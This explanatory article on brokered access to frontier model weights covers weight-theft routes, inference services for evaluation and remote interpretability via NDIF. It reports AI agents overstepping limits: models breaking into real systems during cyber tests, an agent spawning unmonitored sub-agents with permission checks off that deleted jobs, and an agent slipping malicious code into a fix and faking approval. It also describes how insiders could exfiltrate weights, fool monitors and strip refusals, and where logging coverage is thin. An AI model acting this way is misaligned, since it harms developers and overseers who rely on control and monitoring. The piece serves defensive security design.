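# Brokered access to frontier AI models: running research without giving each job the weights

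## What a research job can do when it holds the weights

Brokered access lets researchers run experiments on an AI model without giving their programs the model itself. The program sends a request to a service that holds the model and gets back only the result. Much of the research inside the companies that build frontier models (models at or beyond the best of their time) has instead used scripts that load the model directly. Brokered access is a response to the fact that a script with the model in its memory can do far more than the experiment needs.

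The script loads the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that, together with a fairly short program, make up a language model. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the model's predictions slightly better. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model, alter it or copy it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied weight theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a thief avoids almost the whole expense. The developer also can't recall leaked weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable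 models of its time leaked permanently, and points to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

During training, the developer periodically saves the weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. When the model runs on an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and much everyday research consists of fine-tuning a model in a new way and measuring what changed.

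### The example model

The arithmetic in later sections assumes a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000. Layers are the successive stages of computation, and width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from one layer to the next.

The blogger kipply, in *transformer param count*, shows how to get from those two figures to a size for a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has four matrices of width × width. The feed-forward part has two matrices, each four times that size. Together they make 12 × width² weights per layer, so the whole model has

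12 × 10,000² × 100 = 120 billion weights.

At two bytes per weight, the usual format, the example model's 120 billion weights take up 240 GB. The formula leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, which would add about 1% for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. It also assumes the simplest kind of feed-forward block. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses a three-matrix version and gets 16 × width² weights per layer, which would give the example model 160 billion weights.

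Real frontier models can be much bigger than the example model, even at similar depth and width. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card, describes a Chinese model with 93 layers and a width of 7,168. The formula would give it 57 billion weights, but it has 2.8 trillion because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains 896 alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only 16 of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 TB. It is that small only because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 TB.

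### An ordinary job

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning the example model on 10,000 conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes makes it more honest on a separate set of test questions.

The researcher writes a script, usually in Python, that names the checkpoint, the data and the number of accelerators (the specialised chips that run large models). The researcher then submits the script to a cluster, a pool of machines under a common scheduler. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlines one such set-up as it stood that year. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, managed the jobs, and role-based rules limited what each job could access.

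The scheduler finds free machines and starts the script under a job credential, a digital identity that determines what the job may read and write. The script presents the credential to the storage system, which checks it and sends the checkpoint. At OpenAI, access to storage that held sensitive weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. The script then spreads the 240 GB across the memory of several accelerators. For each batch of conversations, the accelerators compute the activations and the model's predictions, then the gradients, which show which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The script adjusts the weights accordingly. After the last batch, it runs the test questions through the altered model, records the answers and saves a new checkpoint.

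All the checks on who may have the weights happen before the weights reach the accelerators. Approval by two people lets a job read the checkpoint but doesn't limit what the script does afterward. A script written to steal the weights starts with exactly the same read of the checkpoint as a script written to train them.

### What else the script can do

In October 2025 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, published *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, which describes what a job can do when it holds the weights. Most simply, a Python program with the weights in memory can copy them to the machine's disk, and someone can then move them from there.

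A 240 GB file is conspicuous, which helps the defender a little. But machine-learning research routinely produces large files, and Redwood Research notes that an insider could split the weights into fragments and take them out one by one. Twelve 20 GB files would hold the entire example model. A million activations from a model of width 10,000 also take up 20 GB, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, and one common method for studying a model's internals uses 500 million or more.

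OpenAI's 2024 set-up blocked outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations, which makes it harder to move stolen weights out of the network. It gives less protection against copies that stay inside it. If a job's script writes the weights to an ordinary project folder, that folder's permissions control who can read the copy, which remains after the original access grant expires. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a route to theft and warns that they can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

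The script can also run the model with no record of what it produced. A developer's logs and monitors usually sit in the software that serves the model, and a script that does its own inference doesn't have to call that software. Redwood Research mentions two ways an insider could exploit this. The insider could simply misuse the company's most capable model unobserved. Developers also increasingly use models to monitor what staff and AI agents do, so an insider with a private copy could try different tricks on it until one reliably fooled the monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered every inference and training run that used tools.

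The script can also remove the model's safeguards. It can leave out the separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, and it can train out the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors can fine-tune a model for harmful uses or undo its earlier safety training. Attempts to make safeguards resist removal have had little success. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated state-of-the-art methods for removing hazardous knowledge. This evidence concerns models whose weights anyone can download, but a script that holds the weights inside a developer's cluster is in the same position, probably with a better model.

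Finally, the script reveals the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, including the number of layers, the kind of attention and the arrangement of the experts. RAND regards the architecture as harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A thief needs it to run stolen weights, but may be able to work it out from their shape. It is unclear how much a leaked architecture matters by itself. Redwood Research's impression is that architectural changes account for a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer was invented.

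### When an AI agent writes the script

Everything above also applies when an AI agent writes the script, because the storage system checks a credential, and the credential is the same whoever wrote the code. Redwood Research says that its list, which describes human insiders, also applies in full to a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Agents already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, such as the fine-tuning job above. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text context and access to the cluster. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, rather than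 the usual two or three days. Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* cites OpenAI's own figure that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays of running time for every human workday in its research operation. None of these sources gives the share of agent work that involves weights, but the cluster incident shows how natural it is to give an agent access when it is good at solving a problem and needs to see the machines to do so.

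### How common raw-weight access is

Nobody has published a count of how many research jobs have access to the weights. In October 2025, Redwood Research made an "informed guess", not based on a survey, that about 90% of researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers do so with scripts that run on machines with access to the weights. According to the same post, researchers are happy to use a central server when they only need to run models.

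In August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for jobs that execute model-generated code, fewer standing privileges, and a temporary halt to some frontier inference in its research clusters. OpenAI did not mention removing the weights from jobs in the announcement.

### Security levels

RAND's 2024 study also defines the scale that most discussions of weight security use. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, meaning attacks that involve moderate effort or no particular target. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 could plausibly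 stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach.

The scale first addresses insiders at SL3, so the research job belongs at the step from SL2 to SL3. RAND remarks that insiders are among the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, put most frontier developers somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and added that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. This was also a personal estimate.

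### Brokered access

RAND observes that people use model weights constantly, but that most uses do not require flexible read access to all of them. In the honesty experiment, for example, the researcher wants a fine-tuned model's answers to some test questions and has no interest in the 120 billion weights themselves. Brokered access takes advantage of this and comes in three forms.

An inference service runs the model on a job's inputs and returns the outputs. A training service fine-tunes the model on request and keeps the resulting weights on its own machines. The best-known interface of this type is Tinker, which Thinking Machines announced in October 2025 for openly available models. Experiments that need to run their own code beside the weights can use a weight enclave, an isolated environment that holds the weights and runs only approved code. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*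 (Thiergart et al., 2026) specifies enclaves that contain only the necessary software and physically limit how fast data can leave.

Here is the honesty experiment again, first as the researcher would run it with raw-weight access, then with a training service and an inference service.

| Step | With raw-weight access | With brokered access |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | The script runs under a credential that can read the checkpoint | The script runs under a credential that can call the two services and cannot read weight storage |
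| Load | The script reads 240 GB into accelerators it controls | The script sends the name of the checkpoint; the service loads it on its own machines |
| Train | The script computes activations and gradients and changes the weights itself | The script sends the conversations and training settings; the service does the computing and keeps the new weights |
| Test | The script runs the altered model with its own code and logs what its author chose to log | The script sends the test questions; the inference service answers and logs each request |
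| Finish | The script saves a new 240 GB checkpoint wherever its credential allows | The script receives the answers and a record of the training error |

The researcher learns the same thing either way. In the second column, the script has no weights to copy, cannot run the model without leaving a record, and sees little of the architecture. It can still request harmful training, and Redwood Research thinks it is unclear whether a developer can prevent or even detect fine-tuning that someone has disguised as harmless. The servers behind the services also become an obvious target, since they now hold what every script used to hold, though Redwood Research expects defending them to be far easier than policing everyone who can load a checkpoint.

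## Evaluation through an internal inference service

Asking the fine-tuned model the test questions is the easiest part of the honesty experiment to do without direct access to the weights. The researcher sends text and gets text back, and the code that marks the answers can run on any machine.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 test questions and the fine-tuned model already sits behind an inference service. The script sends the first question.

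Each request carries a job credential signed by the scheduler, and the service checks the signature. The credential identifies the job, the person or agent who launched it, and the project, and it expires when the job ends. An API key, the string that customers of a commercial model put in their programs, is a cruder credential because it works for anyone who has it.

Next, the service checks whether the project may use the requested model. The request names one exact version, down to the training step, and lists any special options, such as switching off a filter. If the project may not use that version with those options, the service refuses the request before using any accelerators. A name like "latest" would undermine the check, because the model it refers to could change to one the project isn't allowed to use.

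The service then compares the job's token count with its quota. A thousand 500-token answers, for example, use half a million tokens. The quota prevents a runaway loop from taking capacity that other jobs need, and it limits how much a thief can use a stolen credential.

To run the model, the service splits the question into tokens, adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and passes the result to machines that already have the 240 GB in memory. The model produces the answer one token at a time, each drawn at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Any active filters check both the question and the answer.

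Before it releases the answer, the service records the identity, the model version, the options, the question, the answer and the time in storage that the job cannot edit. If it released the answer first, a crash before logging would lose the record, and somebody may find a way to cause that crash.

Finally, the script receives the text, along with the model version and settings that produced it. The researcher has to rely on the service to report the version correctly. The script grades the answer with its own code. After 1,000 questions, it has received about 2 MB of text from a model 120,000 times that size.

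### Why evaluation suits a shared service

Most evaluations measure how a model responds to an input, so the data they collect is text. This is true even of agentic tests, in which the model works through a task by issuing commands. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and their results go back to the model as text in the next request. A test can run for hours this way without the sandbox ever holding the weights.

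That separation also has some security value. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed environment to the internet. A model that escapes its sandbox in a brokered evaluation finds no weights on the machine, but it might find the job's credential, so the program that calls the inference service should run outside the sandbox.

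Researchers also get their results faster. To produce one token, the accelerators have to read all 240 GB of the example model's weights from memory. Suppose they can do that 50 times a second. A private copy that handles one question at a time then produces 50 tokens a second, and the 1,000 answers take nearly three hours. If the service processes 64 requests together, each read of the weights produces a token for all 64. The same machines then produce about 3,200 tokens a second, and the answers take under three minutes. This is called batching, and larger batches increase throughput until the arithmetic, or the memory that each conversation takes up, becomes the bottleneck.

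A researcher with a private copy can batch too, but the copy sits idle while its owner reads the results. Ten private copies take up 2.4 TB of accelerator memory, when one shared copy might be enough. Each researcher also has to match the code to the checkpoint, spread the model across several chips and get the turn markers right. A mistake in the markers can lower every score without anyone noticing. With a shared service, one team does this setup once for all users.

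### What evaluators need beyond a public API

An ordinary commercial API already offers most of the request path above, but it falls short for research because some of the safeguards that protect the company from its customers also interfere with measurement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what outside evaluators would need to test for dangerous capabilities. Most of that list also applies to a developer's own evaluators, who ask the same models the same questions.

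**Token probabilities.** Suppose a model gives the right letter on a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 2,100 samples to estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point. A single request that returns the probabilities gives it directly. The difference is larger for rare behaviour, because an evaluator needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 answer at least once. Reading the probabilities directly works best for short, fixed answers. If the model reasons at length first, its answer depends on which line of reasoning it happened to take, so the evaluator still has to sample.

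With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full list of probabilities for one token of text takes 131 KB. Returning full lists for the half-million tokens in the honesty test would take 66 GB, against 2 MB for the text, and if jobs routinely exported that much, it would be hard to spot one that was stealing weights. Returning only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step would take about 40 MB. Anyone who collects enough of these probabilities can also work out the model's width and possibly some of its weights.

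**Control over the input and the sampling.** Evaluators often want to write the first words of a model's answer and see how it continues, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply once its answer already opens with "Certainly". Anthropic measures how often its models go along with such prefilled text. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company on a bug in one training dataset that had been teaching an early version of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to behave badly and to admit it. The early version was roughly twice as likely to go along with harmful prefilled text as an earlier model at a comparable point in training. Anthropic restarted training from before the bug. The comparison required prefilling and saved versions from the middle of two training runs, and customers have neither for an unreleased model.

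A related feature is raw completion, in which the service leaves out the turn markers and the model continues a document. Anthropic found that several of its models, run this way, continued partial transcripts from an old experiment on deceptive behaviour as though from memory, which was evidence that the transcripts had accidentally ended up in the training data. Both features add almost nothing to the cost of running the service. The risk is misuse, because text that gets a model past its refusals for a test also works for any other purpose.

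Control over sampling is even easier to provide if the evaluator picks from built-in settings, such as how strongly to favour likely tokens. To support a new sampling method, the service can either run the evaluator's code beside the weights, which defeats much of the service's purpose, or return probabilities and wait for the evaluator to choose each token, which takes 500 round trips for a 500-token answer.

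**Frozen versions.** Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. Old checkpoints are easy to store, but keeping 20 versions of the example model loaded would occupy 4.8 TB of accelerator memory, so a sensible service loads old ones on request, which takes a few minutes. Besides the weights, the service has to freeze the number format, turn markers and filters, because they all affect scores. Even then, two identical requests can produce different outputs, because rounding on the accelerators may depend on which other requests share the batch.

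**Models without their safeguards.** If a model refuses every question about pathogens, a test of its knowledge of pathogens measures only refusals. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with the filters off, and for "helpful-only" versions that were not trained to refuse harmful requests. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its released products, which it describes as standard for such tests. Switching off a filter slightly reduces the computing the service has to do. A helpful-only version is a second set of weights, so the service needs another 240 GB of accelerator memory and has another checkpoint to guard.

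Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues note that this reasoning helps an evaluator tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining to. Public users often see less of it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4 to hinder distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's output. Giving an evaluator the full reasoning therefore also gives them the best material for distillation.

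Evaluators need high rate limits. A test with 500 tasks, 20 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt uses a billion tokens, which is about three and a half days of output from one batched copy of the example model. A customer's rate limit can make such a test impractical, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may be left with too little data for statistically significant results. The same test returns 10,000 transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, that is roughly the volume at which Anthropic starts to count unauthorised copying as a successful distillation attack, provided that the transcripts also make the new model noticeably better at high-risk tasks. Volume alone therefore can't show whether a user is a thorough evaluator or is building a copy.

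### The 2026 taxonomy

Charnock and colleagues sort these features, and several others, into three depths of model access.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do | Which internal service could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its output; use checkpoints from different points in training and helpful-only versions; read the raw reasoning; turn filters on and off | Inference service |
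| Grey-box | Change the sampling method; see token probabilities and raw scores; see the filters' verdicts; observe some activations; fine-tune on custom data | Inference service for the first three; fine-tuning and activations need other interfaces |
| White-box | Read and change activations; get gradients; fine-tune with a custom training objective; inspect the filters directly | Mostly beyond an inference service |

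The authors then combine these kinds of access with how much the developer tells evaluators about the model. Access Level 1 (AL1) pairs black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information and is meant for a significant jump in capability. AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information and is meant for step-changes in capability or cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The authors believe the three levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

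They also give reasons for access that goes deeper than text. Sampling tests only a small fraction of possible inputs, its results depend on the evaluator's prompting skill, and it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. An inference service will therefore miss some of what evaluators want to find. It still covers a wide range of evaluation work, as the table shows, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that even some deeper access could go through an API, with the weights staying on the developer's servers.

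The taxonomy ranks access by how far the evaluator can see inside the model. This is a reasonable guide to what might leak, but a poor guide to what a person could do with the answers. A helpful-only model with its filters off ranks at the shallowest level, alongside ordinary chat. Charnock and colleagues recognise the danger and give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a model to plan a cyberattack. This kind of misuse is the main danger left when a service keeps the weights to itself.

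### The contractors' API key

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a case in which people gained unauthorized access to models without obtaining the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate model responses, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it on models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Access remained possible for several weeks, including about two in which Mythos Preview was reachable with no biological filters to block its answers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody reached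 customer data or breached the core networks.

The weights stayed secure, but several steps of the request path failed. The key identified its holder rather than a job, so it worked just as well for people who were not supposed to have it. It also gave access to models that the contractors' work did not involve. Anthropic contained the access quickly, but only after someone outside the company raised the alarm. Mythos Preview was exposed for roughly 200 times as long as Anthropic took to shut off the access. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the risk as low. thezvi agrees that weapons work was unlikely, but worries far more that the contractors were collecting transcripts for distillation.

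In a second, larger failure in the same place, the biological filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, screened only by the vendors, generated around 133 million exchanges there. A flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could run another Claude model over every human message from the period. The model identified 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, and 62 from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The review is fairly reassuring about the contractors but less so about flags of this kind, because evaluators need such a flag and 50,000 people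 got it through a careless default.

Even authorised evaluators can cause harm when the model's text controls tools. According to ai.rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately enabled. In ten runs, models acted on their own against real targets. One agent offered a software project a genuine bug fix that hid malicious code, then used a second account to fake approval for it.

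### What the logs have to cover

Researchers give up raw-weight access, and in return every use is supposed to be logged. This only works if no one can bypass the log and a person or program reads it.

Anthropic's report describes a failure of the first kind on one of its most sensitive clusters. The company was not logging one employee's AI use, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on the cluster. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These agents were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out about the problem. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. It acknowledges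 that its offline monitoring, in which other models review activity after the fact, still does not cover all employees or all use on clusters with very sensitive resources.

Where Anthropic does monitor, coverage varies widely. One monitor covers all output that includes extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, for most internal users, and 5% of such output elsewhere if it shows signs of tool use. A second covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools and, inconsistently, about 0.02% of everything. The honesty test would seem to fall in that last group because it asks plain questions and uses no tools. If each request had an independent 0.02% chance of review, someone who slipped 100 harmful requests into such a test would have a 98% chance that none were reviewed. At 0.2%, the chance would be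 82%.

These monitors mainly look for models that deceive their users, sabotage their tasks or weaken the company's security. This partly explains the figures. A model that faithfully answers a dishonest employee does none of these things, so a service that gives access to models without filters also needs to monitor the people using it.

Unread logs still have some value, because a company can search them later. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. But one of the four happened in January and was discovered only in August, after an earlier, narrower search had missed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that identifies, in real time, when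 a model aggressively tries to probe or escape its test environment. Preventing irreversible actions requires a check that fast, with the ability to stop the run.

### What the service should expose

A service built with these cases in mind could divide its features like this.

| Feature | By default | Only on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Released models and the project's own fine-tuned versions, each under a fixed name | Unreleased frontier models; other projects' checkpoints; helpful-only versions |
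| Filters | On | Off for a named filter and a named test, with its verdicts still recorded |
| Prompt format | Standard turns, prefilled answers and raw completion, with filters on | Prefilled answers and raw completion with filters off |
| Sampling | Built-in settings | New sampling methods, after the service's own team has reviewed the code |
| Token probabilities | The 20 likeliest tokens at each step | The full list |
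| Reasoning | Visible in full, within the normal quota | Bulk collection |
| Quota | Enough for routine tests, such as 10 million tokens a day | Billion-token runs, for a set period |

Visible reasoning belongs in the default column because many evaluations depend on it and the quota limits how much one person can collect. It is less clear that prefilled answers belong there, and a company with weak filters should probably move them to the column on the right.

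An approval should name the person or agent, the model version, the options and the purpose, and it should expire on a fixed date. Anthropic planned something similar for outside partners in an October 2024 update to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before relaxing a safeguard, it would assess how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the intended use would be. Inside the company, the approval should be tied to the job's identity, so that a copied key won't work elsewhere, and the job should have access only to the models that the approval names. Nobody, including the people who run the service, should be able to request an exemption from logging.

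## Interpretability experiments on a hosted model

Suppose the fine-tuned model from the honesty experiment now admits more mistakes. The researcher can't tell from its answers whether it has become better at noticing mistakes or has only picked up a habit of apologising. The researcher might find out by reading the model's activations while it answers, or by changing some of them to see whether the answer changes. Researchers call such a change an intervention, and they call the study of what goes on inside a model interpretability.

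An ordinary inference service returns text and perhaps some token probabilities, so interpretability researchers usually load the weights and insert their own code between the layers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to run the same experiments on a model that stays on someone else's machines. The researcher writes the experiment with NNsight, a Python library, and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University developed with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

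NDIF hosts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its designers wanted to spare researchers the hardware and engineering. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In 2024, the median open model released was about ten times the size of the median model studied. A central service therefore appeals to researchers even when theft is not a concern.

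### One patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching tests where in a model a piece of information sits. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Without patching, the model completes the second prompt with "Paris". Replacing the early-layer activation at the last token of "Louvre" with the one from the last token of "Colosseum" changes the answer to "Rome". That early activation must already contain enough information about the landmark to determine the city.

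To run this experiment through NDIF, the researcher first loads an outline of the model on their own machine. The outline lists the name, shape and number format of every part, with placeholders in place of the weights. The researcher needs this outline in order to refer to "the output of this layer". The outline would already reveal a secret model's architecture, so a developer that wanted to hide the architecture would have to offer a short list of named access points instead.

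The experiment takes two lines inside a trace, a block of Python that NNsight records and runs later. One line copies the activation from the Colosseum prompt to the Louvre prompt, and the other marks the model's output for saving. When the block ends, NNsight has an intervention graph of the researcher's operations and where each one attaches to the model.

Formally, the model's own computation is a graph C = (V, A, E). V contains values such as activations, A contains operations such as layers, and E contains the arrows between them. The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows connect the graphs:

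- getters, a subset of V × A′, carry values from the model into the researcher's operations;
- setters, a subset of V′ × A, carry the researcher's results back into the model's operations.

In the patching experiment, a getter reads the output of the early layer, the researcher's operation overwrites one vector in it, and a setter passes the edited version to the next layer. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can read layer 5 and use the result to change layer 60, but can't read layer 60 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 60 depends on layer 5.

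Before sending anything to the server, NNsight can test the graph on fake tensors, which are arrays with a shape but no contents. This catches an edit that puts a vector of the wrong length into a layer.

If the researcher sets `remote=True`, NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF with the prompts. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the chosen model. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so NDIF divides it into shards that each hold part of the weights. The head shard receives the request and forwards the entire graph to the others, and all the shards start running it at the same time.

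The shards run both prompts through the layers as usual. At the layer in question, each shard has only a piece of the activation. NDIF gathers the pieces into a complete tensor, makes the copy, splits the edited tensor among the shards again and passes it to the next layer.

A run produces far more intermediate values than a researcher wants to keep. NNsight counts how many later operations will use each value and deletes the value when the count reaches zero. Marking a value with `.save()` adds an operation that does nothing and never releases its input, so the value stays in memory until the run ends. The head shard then puts the saved values in a store, and the researcher's machine downloads them.

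The amount of data sent back therefore depends on what the researcher marked to save. In the example model, the activation moved between the prompts is 10,000 numbers, or 20 KB, and it never leaves the server. The model's full output, a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, is about 3 MB for two 12-token prompts and a vocabulary of 65,536. If the researcher saves only the most likely next token, the server sends back a few bytes.

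A real study repeats the copy at many positions and layers. Trying 12 positions at each of 100 layers takes 1,200 runs. NNsight lets the researcher group runs into a session and send them as one request, so later runs can use values from earlier ones without the researcher downloading those values and uploading them again.

### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on a batch of 32 sentences. They ran it first on a machine reserved for one researcher and then through NDIF.

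| Model | Loading, reserved machine | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, reserved machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF starts much faster than a reserved machine because the model is already in memory, but it is slower at patching for every model, mostly because of communication. For the largest OPT model, the reserved machine takes about 23 seconds longer to load the model but saves 0.85 seconds per run, so it catches up after about 27 runs. For the Llama model, it catches up after about 114 runs. An interpretability researcher can easily do that many in an afternoon, so a service like NDIF won't save much time for someone who already has the hardware.

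The graph itself seems to add very little time. When the researchers ran NNsight locally and compared it with three other interpretability libraries, patching took about the same time in all four.

### Why the code has to travel

Petals, an older system, runs the model on its servers up to a certain layer and sends the activations to the researcher's machine, which changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on the same hardware, with a network that moved about 60 MB a second. The two systems performed similarly when they only ran the model, but NDIF was much faster with interventions because it computed the final metric on the server and returned only that.

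The gap would be worse for an experiment that edits activations while the model writes. Suppose the researcher wants to edit one layer's activations at every token of a 1,000-token answer, and a round trip between the server and the researcher's machine takes 50 ms. The server has to wait at every token, which adds 50 seconds. The example model produces 50 tokens a second for one user, so the answer takes 70 seconds instead of 20. With edits at ten layers, the waiting alone exceeds eight minutes.

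Other users would wait too, because one paused request holds up its whole batch. With 64 requests in the batch, the service's output falls from 3,200 tokens a second to about 900.

Inside a single data centre, a round trip can take less than a millisecond. A developer's own staff might barely notice that delay, so for them the amount of data is a stronger reason to move the code.

### The data problem

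A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations, for example to predict from one layer whether the model is about to give a false answer. Training one might take a million activations, which is 20 GB on the example model.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable concept. Training the autoencoder usually needs 500 million activations, which take up 10 TB, about 40 times as much as the model's weights.

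At 60 MB a second, moving 10 TB of activations takes almost two days. A developer's internal network is much faster, so its researchers could move the data if the security team allowed it. But a thief who hid all the weights in that transfer would increase its size by only 2.4%. Activations can also reveal information about the weights, which is a separate reason not to release activations in bulk.

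The training therefore has to happen on the server. A trained probe on the example model is 10,001 numbers, or 20 KB, a millionth of the size of its training data. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for Llama-3.1-405B that creates a probe and trains it on NDIF's machines. An autoencoder with 100,000 dictionary entries would have about two billion weights and take up 4 GB. The server could train it on the activations as the model produces them, without storing the 10 TB of activations, and keep the trained autoencoder. The researcher would then ask the server which entries are active on a given text.

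### NDIF since the paper

NDIF released NNsight 0.4 in February 2025 and in June previewed version 0.5, which let researchers run any code inside a trace. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, the library captures the researcher's source code and runs it directly in a separate thread. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that layer, then receives the real tensor. Version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for that version, researchers can write ordinary Python against any internal value, including gradients, and send the same trace to NDIF.

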